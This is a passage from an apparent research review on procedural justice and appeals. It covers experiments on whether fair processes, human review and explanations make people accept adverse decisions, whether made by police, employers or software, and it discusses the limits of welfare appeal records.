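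Hamilton also doubted that fair procedures could keep people patient with authorities when outcomes were very bad, for example when people were short of food. Few of the Chicago residents had suffered anything so serious. In the first survey, 56% reported a favourable outcome and 76% were satisfied with their treatment. *Procedural justice in felony cases* studied defendants with far more at stake. But a guilty defendant may accept his sentence because he privately thinks he deserved it, and someone who never owed a debt has no such reason to accept being made to pay it.

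### Why procedure may matter most to those who lose

If people who lose care more about procedure than people who win, an average across both groups will understate what a fair process does for losers. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, looked for such a difference in 45 independent samples of employees, students, people in legal disputes and others. The most common pattern resembled these invented satisfaction scores, on a scale from 1 to 5:

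| Outcome | Unfair process | Fair process | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the benefit | 4.0 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Lost the benefit | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The fair process raises the losers' scores by four times as much as the winners'. But losers who had a fair process still score a point lower than people who kept the benefit after an unfair one. So a fair process can matter most when the outcome is bad and still not make up for it.

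*Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity on Victims and Survivors* (1994) covered people who had lost their jobs, colleagues who had kept theirs, and employees who knew that they would soon have to leave. The first group had experienced a real loss: the researchers found these 218 people waiting in line to apply for unemployment benefits. Across the three groups, people who thought the process unfair reacted worse the more severe they considered the outcome, but severity was unrelated to the reactions of those who thought the process relatively fair. This result may not extend to demands for money that nobody owes, because those are harder to justify than layoffs made for reasons that people accept as genuine, such as falling sales.

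The pattern also appears in behaviour. In an experiment by Jerald Greenberg, which Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe, 102 students did a clerical task and some were underpaid. The underpaid students stole the most money when the experimenter had also set their pay on a poor basis or told them about it insensitively.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld discuss several explanations for why a fair process can make a bad outcome easier to accept. One is that people resent a bad outcome if they can easily imagine a better one and see no justification for what happened. Giving good reasons for the decision makes the better outcome harder to imagine. This helps when the agency was right, but a claimant with an error in her file already knows what the correct calculation would have given her. Another explanation is self-interest, since people can put up with a loss now if they expect the procedure to serve them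 well in future. Welfare claimants have less reason to expect this if the software applies the same faulty rule next month.

The 45 samples give little idea of how large the effect is. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not calculate an average because the studies measured such different reactions. Their main table includes only studies that found a statistically significant interaction on at least one major measure, and a footnote lists others that found no interaction or the opposite one. In one study in the table, only five of 18 possible interactions were significant. The evidence justifies testing whether a fair process has a larger effect on people who lose, but not assuming that it does.

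The pattern can reverse when people judge themselves. Brockner, in *High procedural fairness*, discusses a smaller group of studies in which outcomes influenced self-esteem more when the procedure was fair. People who lose after a careful hearing find it harder to blame the authority. A wrongly accused claimant might leave such a hearing thinking better of the agency and worse of herself. If the agency measured only her opinion of it, it would record an improvement.

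### Following the effect from procedure to acceptance

Most research on the fair process effect studies how fair people think a procedure is, rather than the effect of the procedure itself. Of the two, an agency can directly change only the procedure. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 500 articles on procedural fairness and found only 52 with experiments that varied the actual procedure. Just three of those measured decision acceptance.

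They therefore ran 28 experiments of their own in Sweden, 19 with short written scenarios and nine in school classes. They varied the procedure, matched the outcome to what each participant had wanted, and measured perceived fairness and acceptance. Their model has four main links:

| Link | Effect it describes |
|---|---|
| A | Actual procedure on perceived fairness |
| B | Perceived fairness on acceptance |
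| C | Outcome favourability on perceived fairness |
| D | Outcome favourability directly on acceptance |

A procedure influences acceptance by changing how fair people think it was, so its effect is A × B, where A is the procedure's effect on perceived fairness and B is the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance. An outcome also affects how fair people think the procedure was (C), and it affects acceptance directly (D), so its total effect is C × B + D.

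Invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose every measure runs from 0 to 1, and that A is 0.3, B is 0.4, C is 0.3 and D is 0.35. Replacing an unfair procedure with a fair one raises perceived fairness by 0.3. Each full point of perceived fairness raises acceptance by 0.4. The procedure's total effect is:

A × B = 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

For the outcome, it is:

C × B + D = (0.3 × 0.4) + 0.35 = 0.47

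People notice the fairer procedure, and perceived fairness influences acceptance. But improving the procedure has only about a quarter of the effect of giving people what they want, because its effect on acceptance is the product of two fractions, which is smaller than either. A researcher who measured only B, the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance, would report a substantial 0.4 and might greatly overstate to an agency how much a better hearing would increase acceptance.

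Three experiments varied how a decision was made. In the first, adults waiting for trains and buses in Gothenburg read that their municipality had decided whether to ban religious symbols in schools, either through a local referendum or through expert officials. In the second, school classes received real money, and an outside decision-maker chose whether they would give it to charity or spend it on a celebration. Only some classes could discuss the choice beforehand. The third used a national sample and compared a referendum with a local council decision in a live political dispute over banning begging.

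| Estimate | Gothenburg adults (312) | School classes, voice (118) | National sample (1,001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: procedure on perceived fairness | 0.285 | 0.166 | 0.123 |
| B: perceived fairness on acceptance | 0.378 | 0.266 | 0.467 |
| A × B | 0.108 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| Total effect of procedure | 0.097 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| C: outcome on perceived fairness | 0.196 | 0.297 | 0.258 |
| D: outcome directly on acceptance | 0.323 | 0.098 | 0.295 |
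| Total effect of outcome | 0.397 | 0.177 | 0.416 |

The total effect of procedure differs slightly from A × B because the statistical model also allows procedure to affect acceptance other than through perceived fairness. Respondents rated their acceptance on a seven-point scale. In the national sample, the referendum raised acceptance by about 0.14 points, too little to distinguish from zero, while a favourable outcome raised it by about 2.5 points.

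Perceived fairness predicted acceptance in each of the first 27 experiments, as Tyler would expect. The outcome had a significant total effect in all 27, but the procedure had one in only seven. Among the experiments that varied how a given body reached its decision, the largest procedural effect (0.135) came from one in which the experimenter disliked the result of a class vote and forced the pupils to vote again. That suggests it may be easier to lose acceptance through an obviously rigged procedure than to gain it by improving a passable one.

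These findings are compatible with Tyler's. He compared reactions after controlling for perceived fairness, which removes any effect that outcomes have through it. Esaiasson and colleagues included that effect. They also assumed that perceived fairness causes acceptance and never the reverse, which favours procedural justice theory. If people conclude that a procedure was fair because they have already accepted the decision, the true B is smaller than their estimates.

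### Do the results apply to decisions about individuals?

Esaiasson and colleagues warn against applying results about policy decisions to decisions about individuals. A ban on begging affects everyone in a municipality, while an official who rejects a building permit or stops a benefit exercises power over one person. Psychologists have suggested that procedure matters less when people react collectively to a policy than when they face an official alone. If so, the Swedish figures would understate how far a good appeal can make up for a bad outcome. But Esaiasson and colleagues also point out that many laboratory experiments on individual decisions found much larger effects for outcomes than for procedures. The researchers who ran those experiments treated the outcome effects only as a check that the experiment had worked.

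In an experiment closer to welfare decisions, *Will citizens take no for an answer?*, Esaiasson (2010) gave people scenarios in which an official always refused a request but behaved in different ways. The official's conduct affected whether people accepted the refusal, but much less than how fairly they felt the official had treated them. The gap between the effects of actual and perceived treatment therefore also appears outside policy decisions.

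How far a fair process makes up for a bad outcome also depends on how much people lose and what they are asked. Magalhães and Abril's *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support* adapted the Swedish model for an online survey of 939 people in Portugal. Participants imagined that their own mayor had paid to make public buildings accessible to people with disabilities instead of restoring local heritage. Giving citizens a chance to speak had a total effect of 0.42 on satisfaction with the mayor's office, twice the 0.20 for getting the preferred outcome. But nobody lost much, since both projects were worthwhile, and the question was about the authority instead of the decision. Arnesen's *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* asked about the decision itself in two population survey experiments. People found it much more acceptable when it went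 their way, and having influence over it generally made no difference.

A mistaken benefit decision affects an individual, like the refusals in Esaiasson's scenarios, but it does serious harm. It seems most plausible that a fair appeal will improve people's opinion of the agency more than it increases their acceptance of the decision.

### Trials that changed how police behaved

Researchers have studied the police to test whether real officials can treat people more fairly and whether people notice when they do, which scenarios cannot show. *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing* (Tyler et al., 2015) describes how procedural justice research encouraged a shift from relying mainly on punishment towards earning public trust. Police forces that trained their officers on this basis needed to know whether the training worked.

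In a study published in 2013, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations in Queensland, Australia, to the usual routine or a new script. Under the script, officers explained why they were stopping drivers, asked for their views on policing and thanked them. These stops took about 90 seconds instead of 20. Drivers who heard the script thought the officers were fairer and had more favourable views of the police in general. But only about 13% of drivers returned the study's questionnaire, and most had experienced nothing worse than a short delay.

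Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford adapted the trial for traffic stops in Scotland over the winter of 2013–14 and found the opposite. Drivers in areas using the new approach trusted the officers less and were less satisfied with their conduct than drivers in the comparison areas. This was the trial whose questionnaires separated moral obligation from fear, and very few drivers returned them. MacQueen and Bradford later talked to the officers and concluded that poor communication and low morale during a reorganisation of the force had contributed to the failure. Officers who resent a script may sound insincere when they read it. An agency could have the same problem if it told overworked reviewers to sound sympathetic on the phone.

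David Weisburd and colleagues (2022) tested much more intensive training, lasting 40 hours, in three American cities. They randomly assigned 120 hot spots, small areas with a lot of crime, to patrols by officers with the extra training or to standard patrols. Observers found that the trained officers treated people more fairly. These officers also made fewer arrests, and crime in their hot spots fell by 14% relative to the others. Residents there were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force, but residents' views of police legitimacy and procedural justice did not differ significantly between the two groups.

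The trials differ in whom the researchers surveyed. The Australian and Scottish drivers had just met an officer, whereas many residents of a hot spot would have had no recent contact with one. Treating a few people better may take a long time to change a neighbourhood's opinion of the police, if it ever does. The same could happen if an agency improved its appeals and researchers then surveyed everyone who had lost a benefit, including people who never appealed.

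The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in 2017 that researchers had not shown that fairer policing increases legitimacy, or that greater legitimacy in turn improves compliance. Tyler agreed that there were few experiments in policing, but replied that experiments in other settings, together with other causal studies, justified going ahead with reform. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) answered that their objection was more basic than the lack of a randomised trial. Perceptions of fair treatment and perceptions of legitimacy can go together, they argued, without better treatment having produced either, since a person's history with the police, or a neighbour's, could influence both. *The limits of procedural justice* similarly finds convincing evidence of an association but little evidence that deliberate reforms substantially improve cooperation.

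The 2022 trial strengthens the case for fair policing but does not settle this dispute. Training changed how officers behaved and crime fell, but perceived legitimacy, which was supposed to connect the two, did not measurably change. An agency may have good reasons to treat appellants better even if they do not come to see it as more legitimate. In that case, it should report the benefits of better treatment and not claim to have restored legitimacy.

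### When people are certain about the right outcome

The psychologist Linda Skitka argued that procedures matter little to people with a strong moral conviction about the outcome. In an experiment she and David Houston published in 2001, participants read about a defendant who was either executed after a full trial or killed by a vigilante. If they knew he was guilty, they thought his death was about equally fair in both cases. If they knew he was innocent, a full trial did not make his death seem fair to them. The procedure influenced their view of the outcome only when his guilt was uncertain.

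One explanation, which *How do the courts create popular legitimacy?* sets out, is that people treat the fairness of a court's procedures as evidence of how likely it is to have found the truth and punished justly. Someone who already knows the truth doesn't need that evidence. A neighbour may take a careful hearing as a sign that the claimant probably owed the money, but the claimant already knows from her payslips whether she did.

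Jaime Napier and Tyler re-examined the evidence in 2008 and disagreed that moral conviction overrides procedural justice. They argued that people with strong convictions still consider procedures when deciding whether to accept a decision. Someone can think an outcome is wrong and still feel bound by it, as voters do when they accept an election their party lost. Elizabeth Mullen and Skitka replied the same year that convictions often override concerns about procedure. Because they said "often" and not "always", their claim allows for both effects. Part of the disagreement is about whether to ask people if the outcome was fair or if they will accept it.

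In Esaiasson's scenarios about refusals, people who believed they had a moral right to a favourable decision were less likely to accept the refusal, however the official treated them. That belief also changed how much the official's actual conduct mattered, but not how much perceived fairness did. Many wrongly harmed claimants will correctly believe they have such a right.

### What to expect among people whom an agency wrongly harmed

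Most people who win their appeals will probably accept the decision, but that is weak evidence that the hearing helped, because winning restored their benefit and may also have led them to rate the hearing as fair. Comparing people who lost after a good hearing with similar people who lost after a poor one is more informative. Those who had a good hearing should be less resentful and think better of the agency, although neither group is likely to accept the decision as readily as people who won.

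Researchers should also group people who lost by whether the decision was wrong, where an independent check of the files can establish that. Fair procedures should raise acceptance more among people who were unsure of their entitlement than among people who can prove it. If people with proof accept the decision just as readily after a good hearing, researchers should look closely at their answers on resignation and ask whether the hearing led them to doubt a sound claim.

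The effects could easily be too small for an ordinary survey to detect. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

People per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

Suppose acceptance is scored from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Detecting an effect of 0.1, about the size in the Gothenburg experiment, requires 144 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.024, as in the national sample, requires 2,500 per group. A survey of 200 appellants that finds no difference therefore can't rule out a small benefit from a fair process.

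The effect will be even smaller across the whole harmed population. In the invented agency, only 1,000 of the 10,000 people with adverse decisions appealed. If a better hearing raised acceptance by 0.12 among those 1,000 and did nothing for the others, average acceptance among all 10,000 would rise by 0.012. Tyler's finding about people who knew where to complain gives some reason to hope that a good appeal system also reassures people who never use it. But they have to know the system exists, and claimants who have given up on the agency may not believe the agency would listen.

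## Experiments on appeals, human review and explanations for algorithmic decisions

The research on courts, police and employers mostly concerned decisions made by people. Researchers have studied reactions to decisions made by software mainly through vignettes, short invented stories that differ in a few details, such as whether the person in the story can appeal. They assign the versions at random, so if ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the changed detail must have caused the difference. Most participants come from paid survey websites and have lost nothing themselves from the decisions they rate.

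### Appeals against companies and social media platforms

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, ran nine surveys, each with 384 to 538 American participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for short online tasks. Each participant read 20 to 30 stories about a company using a computer program to choose advertisements or songs, take down videos, hire staff or pay insurance claims. Some surveys added whether the result was good or bad for the person, or said that the program had partly relied on the person's race or the day of the week. Some also mentioned a safeguard, such as notifying people that a computer had made the decision or letting them appeal to a review board. After each story, participants used a slider with hidden values from −100 to +100 to show how much they agreed that "This decision is legitimate".

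Four of the surveys compared appeals with mere notice:

| What the stories included besides a safeguard | Effect of a bad outcome | Effect of an appeal, compared with notice |
|---|---|---|
| Type of decision only | not tested | +4.54 |
| Good or bad outcome | −27.43 | +8.33 |
| Race or day of the week in some stories | not tested | +1.10 |
| Outcome, and race or day of the week in some stories | −16.68 | +1.65 |

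In the survey with outcomes but no dubious factors, offering an appeal offset about 30% of the penalty for a bad outcome. The 8.33 points are an average over good and bad outcomes, and appeals seem to help more after bad ones. Martin and Waldman also compared this survey with an earlier one that mentioned no safeguards. Decisions with bad outcomes averaged −4.07 in the earlier survey and 17.89 in the later one if the company offered an appeal. However, different people answered the two surveys, and some of the 22-point difference might have come from telling the person anything at all. Even with an appeal, decisions with bad outcomes scored well below those with good ones.

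Once some of the stories included race or the day of the week, the effect of an appeal was too small to distinguish from zero. Comparisons between surveys again gave a somewhat larger effect of about ten points for decisions that used race, but those decisions still scored around −33 when the outcome was bad. This is discouraging for cases like Robodebt, because people who object to the rule itself may not care much about the chance to have somebody check the calculation.

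One result suggests that the slider didn't measure how seriously people took the harm. A bad outcome lowered ratings by about 60 points for decisions about advertisements and songs, but by only about 27 for decisions about jobs and insurance claims. Martin and Waldman think people may expect a computer to get easy decisions right and so rate it lower when it fails. That is a reasonable way to judge a program, but it doesn't take into account how much the affected person lost.

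Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, compared several forms of appeal with no appeal in a large online experiment on content moderation, the removal of posts and accounts that break a platform's rules. None of the appeals improved people's ratings of fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or their feeling of control. The appeals that users wrote help explain why. Some users disputed the particular decision, but others objected to the purpose of moderation, to automation or to the inconsistency of the whole system, and an appeal that can only restore one post doesn't address those objections.

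People can win an appeal and still object to the system. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook's algorithms suspended Native American users, including Lance Brown Eyes, for breaking a rule that people must use their real names. Facebook restored his name but did not change the system, and he publicly urged others to fight. A survey that asked him only whether he accepted the final decision on his account would have missed his anger at the system. The company changed its process only after the community went to the press. In the paper's nine workshops, 33 people from groups that moderation had harmed designed their own improvements. They wanted better communication, more compassion and a role in decisions for people like themselves.

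### A refused loan that the applicant can dispute

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) found in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that offering an appeal made a process seem fairer. They told 267 people that a bank had refused Kim a loan for a house or a holiday. Some read that Kim could not dispute the refusal. Others read that Kim could object and send more information, or could ask a different human to decide again. The researchers also varied whether the bank explained the refusal and whether an employee checked uncertain cases.

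Participants rated seven aspects of the procedure from −3 to +3. The right to dispute the refusal accounted for about 14% of the variation in their average ratings that the other factors left unexplained. That is a large effect for this kind of experiment, but some of it comes from the questionnaire. One of the seven items, "correctability", refers directly to having an appeal process. Anyone who had read the story carefully would rate it higher if Kim could appeal, which raised the average. On that item alone, the right to appeal accounted for 46% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained.

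The item on voice is more informative. Without an appeal, participants rated Kim's voice at −1.84 on average. This rating rose to −0.81 when Kim could object and to −0.65 when Kim could ask for a new reviewer. Ratings of Kim's influence over the result rose less, from −1.69 to −1.21 and −1.30 respectively. So participants thought an appeal gave Kim more say, but on the whole they still thought Kim had little. The kind of appeal the bank offered made no significant difference to ratings of the procedure's overall fairness.

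### What an explanation is good for

In the same experiment, participants who received an explanation of how much each piece of information had counted, and of what would have changed the result, thought the bank had informed Kim better. But the explanation did not significantly improve their average rating of the procedure, and it did not make the right to appeal more valuable to them.

That last result seems odd, because a person needs information to argue against a decision. Huang and Grote define contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. They point out that this information doesn't have to be an explanation. For example, if the bank disclosed that its model was very uncertain about Kim, Kim could argue that the refusal was poorly supported without knowing how the model worked.

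Kim's story could not show whether explanations help in this way, because nothing in it suggested that Kim's file contained an error. Of the 134 participants who saw explanations, 21 said they liked getting information that Kim could act on. They seem to have read the explanation mainly as advice for the next application.

Before the main experiment, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 other people which explanations would best help someone contest a refusal. An account of what would have changed the result received 17% of the choices, and the same account combined with the weight of each factor received 29%. Nearly half of these people wanted to dispute the factors or their weights. But they were guessing what would be useful, and nobody checked whether they could write a successful objection. Researchers could test this by putting a false income in Kim's file, giving participants different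 explanations, and counting how many find the error.

### When a human makes a difference

Adding a human had no clear benefit in some experiments and a large one in others. Martin and Waldman found that hiring a professional to oversee the program did not make decisions seem more legitimate than notice alone did, and in one survey it made them seem less legitimate. In the loan experiment, having an employee check uncertain cases did not make the procedure seem fairer. But Waldman and Martin's companion study of government decisions, *Governing algorithmic decisions*, found that human oversight raised perceived legitimacy even when the system was likely to make significant errors. The gain was greatest for important decisions, such as parole, policing and health care.

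The stakes and the human's role may each account for part of the difference. Kim's bank employee looked only at cases in which the software had low confidence, so no human would have looked at most applicants' files. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues tested a more active role in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025). Their 223 participants read about a city searching for illegal holiday rentals. Either the software sent a warning letter itself, or it gave its assessment to a civil servant, who decided whether to send one.

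Participants thought the civil servant and software together were more competent than the software alone. They also rated the pair as more benevolent, though the average rating rose only from −1.68 to −0.49 on a scale from −3 to +3. People who saw the decision-maker as more competent and honest also thought the process was fairer, so involving a human can make a process seem fairer even if people still don't see it as benevolent.

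The largest effect of human involvement comes from *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), which asked 1,919 American job seekers to each make eight choices between pairs of hiring systems. In this conjoint experiment, six features of the systems varied independently, which allows researchers to estimate how much each feature adds to the chance that people choose a system.

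| Feature of the hiring system | Change in the probability that people choose it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.287 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | +0.257 |
| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, instead of 30% | +0.285 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | +0.156 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | +0.129 |
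| Meaningful explanation | +0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | +0.068 |

The 0.156 for human re-review means that people chose systems with this kind of appeal about 58% of the time and systems without it about 42% of the time. They valued having a human involved in the original decision about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%.

The first two rows of the table show a preference of only 0.03 for a system in which a human could see every application over one in which an AI screened applicants first and could reject them before a human saw them. This preference did not grow when wrongful rejections were more common. These results make it doubtful that job seekers wanted a human to look at their application. They may have responded to the words "human decides" without thinking through who would see their file.

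An agency could therefore make its system more popular by adding an official who almost never changes a decision. Wang and colleagues warn that reviewers can defer to the recommendation they are supposed to check. Researchers who study a real review process should measure how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they change the result, because claimants' ratings may not reveal either.

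### Do people want errors corrected or a chance to persuade someone?

Lyons and colleagues' 2022 study of refused loans, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that people gave more weight to the type and speed of a review than to who carried it out. People still tend to prefer human reviewers, and Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) examined why in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*. They found a stronger preference among people with a greater desire for control over their lives. They attribute this to people expecting a human to be easier to influence than software, and so more likely to give them the outcome they want.

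This resembles Thibaut and Walker's view that people value a hearing for the control it gives them. The rival view is that a hearing also signals respect. Wang and colleagues designed their experiment to test one version of the control account, in which job seekers value appeals only because appeals correct errors. If that were true, appeals should be worth more to them when a system makes more errors. But the value of an appeal stayed nearly constant as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%, and the statistical test ruled out a change of more than 0.03.

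A rough calculation shows how far this is from what the error-correction account predicts. Cutting wrongful rejections by 20 percentage points was worth 0.285, or about 0.014 per point. To be worth 0.156, an appeal would have to prevent about 11 wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants. At an error rate of 20%, that means correcting 55% of the errors. If applicants expected appeals to correct 55% of errors at every error rate, an appeal would be worth:

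0.55 × 10 × 0.01425 = 0.078 at an error rate of 10%

0.55 × 30 × 0.01425 = 0.235 at an error rate of 30%

The predicted increase of 0.157 is about five times the largest change compatible with the test results. Wang and colleagues could not rule out that applicants were thinking only about errors but expected appeals to work less well at employers that make more mistakes. But the value would stay constant at 0.156 only if applicants believed that appeals correct nearly every error at the most accurate employers and only about a third at the least accurate.

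The result suggests that people don't see appeals only as a way to fix mistakes, but it doesn't establish that they want respect instead. A job seeker whom the employer correctly rejected may still hope to persuade a human reviewer to change the decision, and that hope need not depend on the error rate. This would fit Lyons and colleagues' findings on control. To separate this hope from a desire for respect, researchers could offer some people a respectful review that cannot change the result, and others a curt one that can.

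### Offering an appeal, using it, and winning or losing

Several of these experiments disagree partly because they tested different things. In Martin and Waldman's surveys and the loan experiment, participants only read that someone could appeal. Vaccaro and colleagues studied how people experience contesting a decision, and could analyse appeals. Lyons and colleagues compared kinds of review in 2022. Yurrita and colleagues point out that rating different appeals is not the same as rating a process that offers one. For example, someone can prefer a quick review to a slow one but have a low opinion of both.

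A claimant's experience doesn't stop once she learns that she can appeal. She may decide not to, or she may appeal and then win or lose, and each of these can affect her view of the agency differently. For the whole harmed population, the average effect of having an appeal is:

Average change = (1 − u) × N + u × [w × W + (1 − w) × L]

Here u is the share of people who appeal and w is the share of appellants who win. N is the average change in perceived legitimacy among people who never appeal, W the change among winners, and L the change among losers.

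In the invented agency from the start, 10% of people appealed and 60% of them won. Suppose that having the right to appeal raises legitimacy by 0.1 points among people who never use it, on a scale from 1 to 5. Winning raises it by 1.2, and losing lowers it by 0.5 because the appeal took months and came to nothing. The average change is:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (0.6 × 1.2 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.14

The agency gains a little overall even though the appeal makes things worse for everyone who loses. A vignette that just mentions an appeal comes closest to estimating N, and only for people who know the appeal exists. It does not estimate L, which an institution needs if it says its appeals help even those who lose.

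Preferring a system is also different from accepting its decisions. In the hiring experiment, people had to choose one of two systems even if they disliked both. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by also asking how acceptable each system was, and the features ranked in a similar order. But people gave these answers before any employer had rejected them. A job seeker may prefer a system with an appeal and still not accept a rejection from it.

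The same study shows that people may use a system they consider illegitimate. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on average and their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 150 of them, or 7.8%, doubted its legitimacy but intended to apply anyway. Job applicants can look for another employer, but a person who depends on a benefit usually has only one agency to deal with.

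### Imagined harm and a lost income

Yurrita and colleagues wrote about Kim in the third person so that participants' own outcomes would not influence how they judged the procedure. But this means participants lost nothing themselves, unlike people harmed by a real decision, and it's unclear which way that shifts the results. People who lose something may care more about fair treatment than onlookers do, as Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review suggests, or they may care so much about the money that fair treatment hardly matters to them.

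The experiments are also much shorter than the experience they simulate. Martin and Waldman's participants rated 20 to 30 decisions in about ten minutes, or roughly 20 to 30 seconds each. Someone whose benefit stops may live with the decision for months, borrow money to pay the rent, and worry that every letter from the agency will bring more bad news. They also know things that no participant knew about Kim, such as how much they earned and whether they reported it.

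Appeals in these experiments placed no burden on participants. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real appeals involve delay, effort and uncertain results, and they told participants only that a review was available, not how well it worked. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025) highlights that contesting a decision requires cooperation, so a claimant may also need other people's help. Social media clearly shows that an appeal can be available without working well. In *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok*, Carolina Are studied people who had lost content or accounts and found worrying gaps in the automated appeals they used to try to recover them.

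Survey websites also leave out many of the people whom automated welfare decisions are likely to harm. In the loan experiment, 60% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and all were highly proficient in English. Martin and Waldman accepted only workers with an approval rate above 95% on previous tasks. This common way to exclude careless respondents also excludes people who are used to having their work rejected. A claimant who can't follow an official letter, or who has no computer, would probably not take part in any of these studies.

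An experiment with invented stakes may not show how people react to real decisions, even if its participants have relevant experience. Before their experiment on holiday rentals, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to visitors. Nearly all of them cared whether the software applied definite rules or calculated a probability, and many wanted the city to tell them which rule they had broken. In the experiment, whether the software used rules or probabilities had no effect on how honest participants thought the decision-maker was. Perhaps the interviewees had more to fear from the city than the participants did, or perhaps people say that a feature matters when an interviewer asks about it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

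Researchers have occasionally surveyed people after real sanctions. Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues questioned 10,487 people who had broken Twitter's rules and compared their answers with their behavior on the platform. These people were reacting to an actual decision, so their answers are more relevant to harmed people than ratings of Kim's loan. But losing a post is much less serious than losing an income, and the Twitter users had broken a rule, whereas many claimants had done nothing wrong.

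### What role-play can still establish

Surveys about imaginary cases can predict some real decisions well. In 2015, Jens Hainmueller and colleagues compared survey participants' choices between imaginary immigrants with Swiss voters' decisions on real citizenship applicants. The same characteristics mattered in both, and to a similar degree. However, the voters were deciding about strangers, as the survey participants were, so this was a much easier test than using people's reactions to an imagined loss of a benefit to predict their reactions to a real loss.

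Vignettes are most useful for questions that researchers could not ethically study by experimenting on claimants. Martin and Waldman could vary race in a story, for example, but it would be wrong to cut off people's benefits because of their race to see whether an appeal consoles them. Vignettes also make it easy to compare many versions of a safeguard before an agency builds one. If five versions of an appeal letter all leave participants unaware of the deadline, the agency can discard them without sending any to claimants.

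Results from tests of understanding should apply to real cases better than ratings of fairness do. A claimant has more reason than a paid volunteer to check a letter for mistakes, and she knows her own income, but she may also be frightened and short of time. If well-educated volunteers cannot find a planted error when they have the explanation, an agency has good reason to doubt that claimants will.

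Researchers can make the loss slightly more real by promising participants a small bonus and having software withhold it, sometimes by mistake. They can then let a random subset of participants appeal, and record the answers of those who win and those who lose separately. Losing a two-dollar bonus is much less serious than losing an income, and the researchers would have to pay everyone in full afterwards. But the experiment would measure how people react to losing their own appeal, which none of the stories about Kim could do.

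## What appeal records in welfare and policing show and leave out

Researchers who withhold a two-dollar bonus by mistake know whom they wronged and can ask all of them about it, but a welfare agency or police force usually has only its appeal records. These records concern real losses, and they show how many people disputed a decision and how many won. They don't show what those people believed, and they leave out anyone who didn't complain.

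### The steps from a decision to a repair

An appeal comes late in a sequence of steps. The agency makes a decision and sends notice of it. A claimant who recognises a possible error can ask the agency for an internal review. If the agency stands by its decision, she can appeal to an independent body such as a tribunal. If she wins, the agency still has to pay what it owes her and correct her file. An agency can date most of these steps, but it doesn't know when, or whether, a claimant recognised an error.

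In a 1980 article, the legal scholars William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat described how disputes begin. People first have to see that something has harmed them (naming), then hold somebody else responsible (blaming), and finally ask that person or organisation for a remedy (claiming). A claimant whose monthly payment drops by $80 may not notice, or may assume that she reported her hours wrongly. Her case enters the agency's appeal records only if she concludes that the agency is at fault and asks for the money back.

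Automated decisions make naming and blaming harder, because the decision letter may not reveal what the software did. Even officials disagree about who is to blame for some errors. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sometimes attributes an overpayment to the claimant because she misreported income from another benefit, although the department pays that benefit itself. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) repeats the public spending watchdog's view that these are the department's errors. A claimant told that the mistake was hers has little reason to dispute it.

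A challenge can also fail after a person has decided to make it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five kinds of failure. The person may not know the reason for a decision, or may know it but lack the evidence to test it. She may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or may appeal to a body that has no clear standards. She may also win and see nothing change, for example when a credit bureau admits an error but leaves it in her record.

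### Why people don't appeal, or give up partway

Dave Cowan and Simon Halliday interviewed people in two English local authorities who had been refused help with homelessness and had not asked for an internal review. In *The Appeal of Internal Review* (2003), they found that some did not know they could ask for one. Others knew but expected the same officials to reach the same answer, or thought the rules left no room for argument. Many were worn out by applying. A few were satisfied with what they had been offered or had found somewhere else to live.

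An internal review can end a dispute because someone who reads a second refusal may take it as final, or may not have the energy to gather her evidence again for a tribunal. People who continue often need help. Hazel Genn and Yvette Genn found in a 1989 study of British tribunals that a skilled representative raised the chance of winning a social security appeal from 30% to 48%. So some unrepresented people probably lost appeals they could have won, and an upheld decision is not necessarily right.

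Court cases are an even more selective record. Stewart collected 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions. Of the 120 that had ended, the challengers had won 102, or 85%. People who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, while those who obtained none won one of 11. Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, so it does not show that nearly everyone would win if given the evidence. Not knowing the reason for a decision was the main obstacle in only 7% of the cases, probably because people who don't know why they were refused seldom sue.

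### What a 60% overturn rate leaves open

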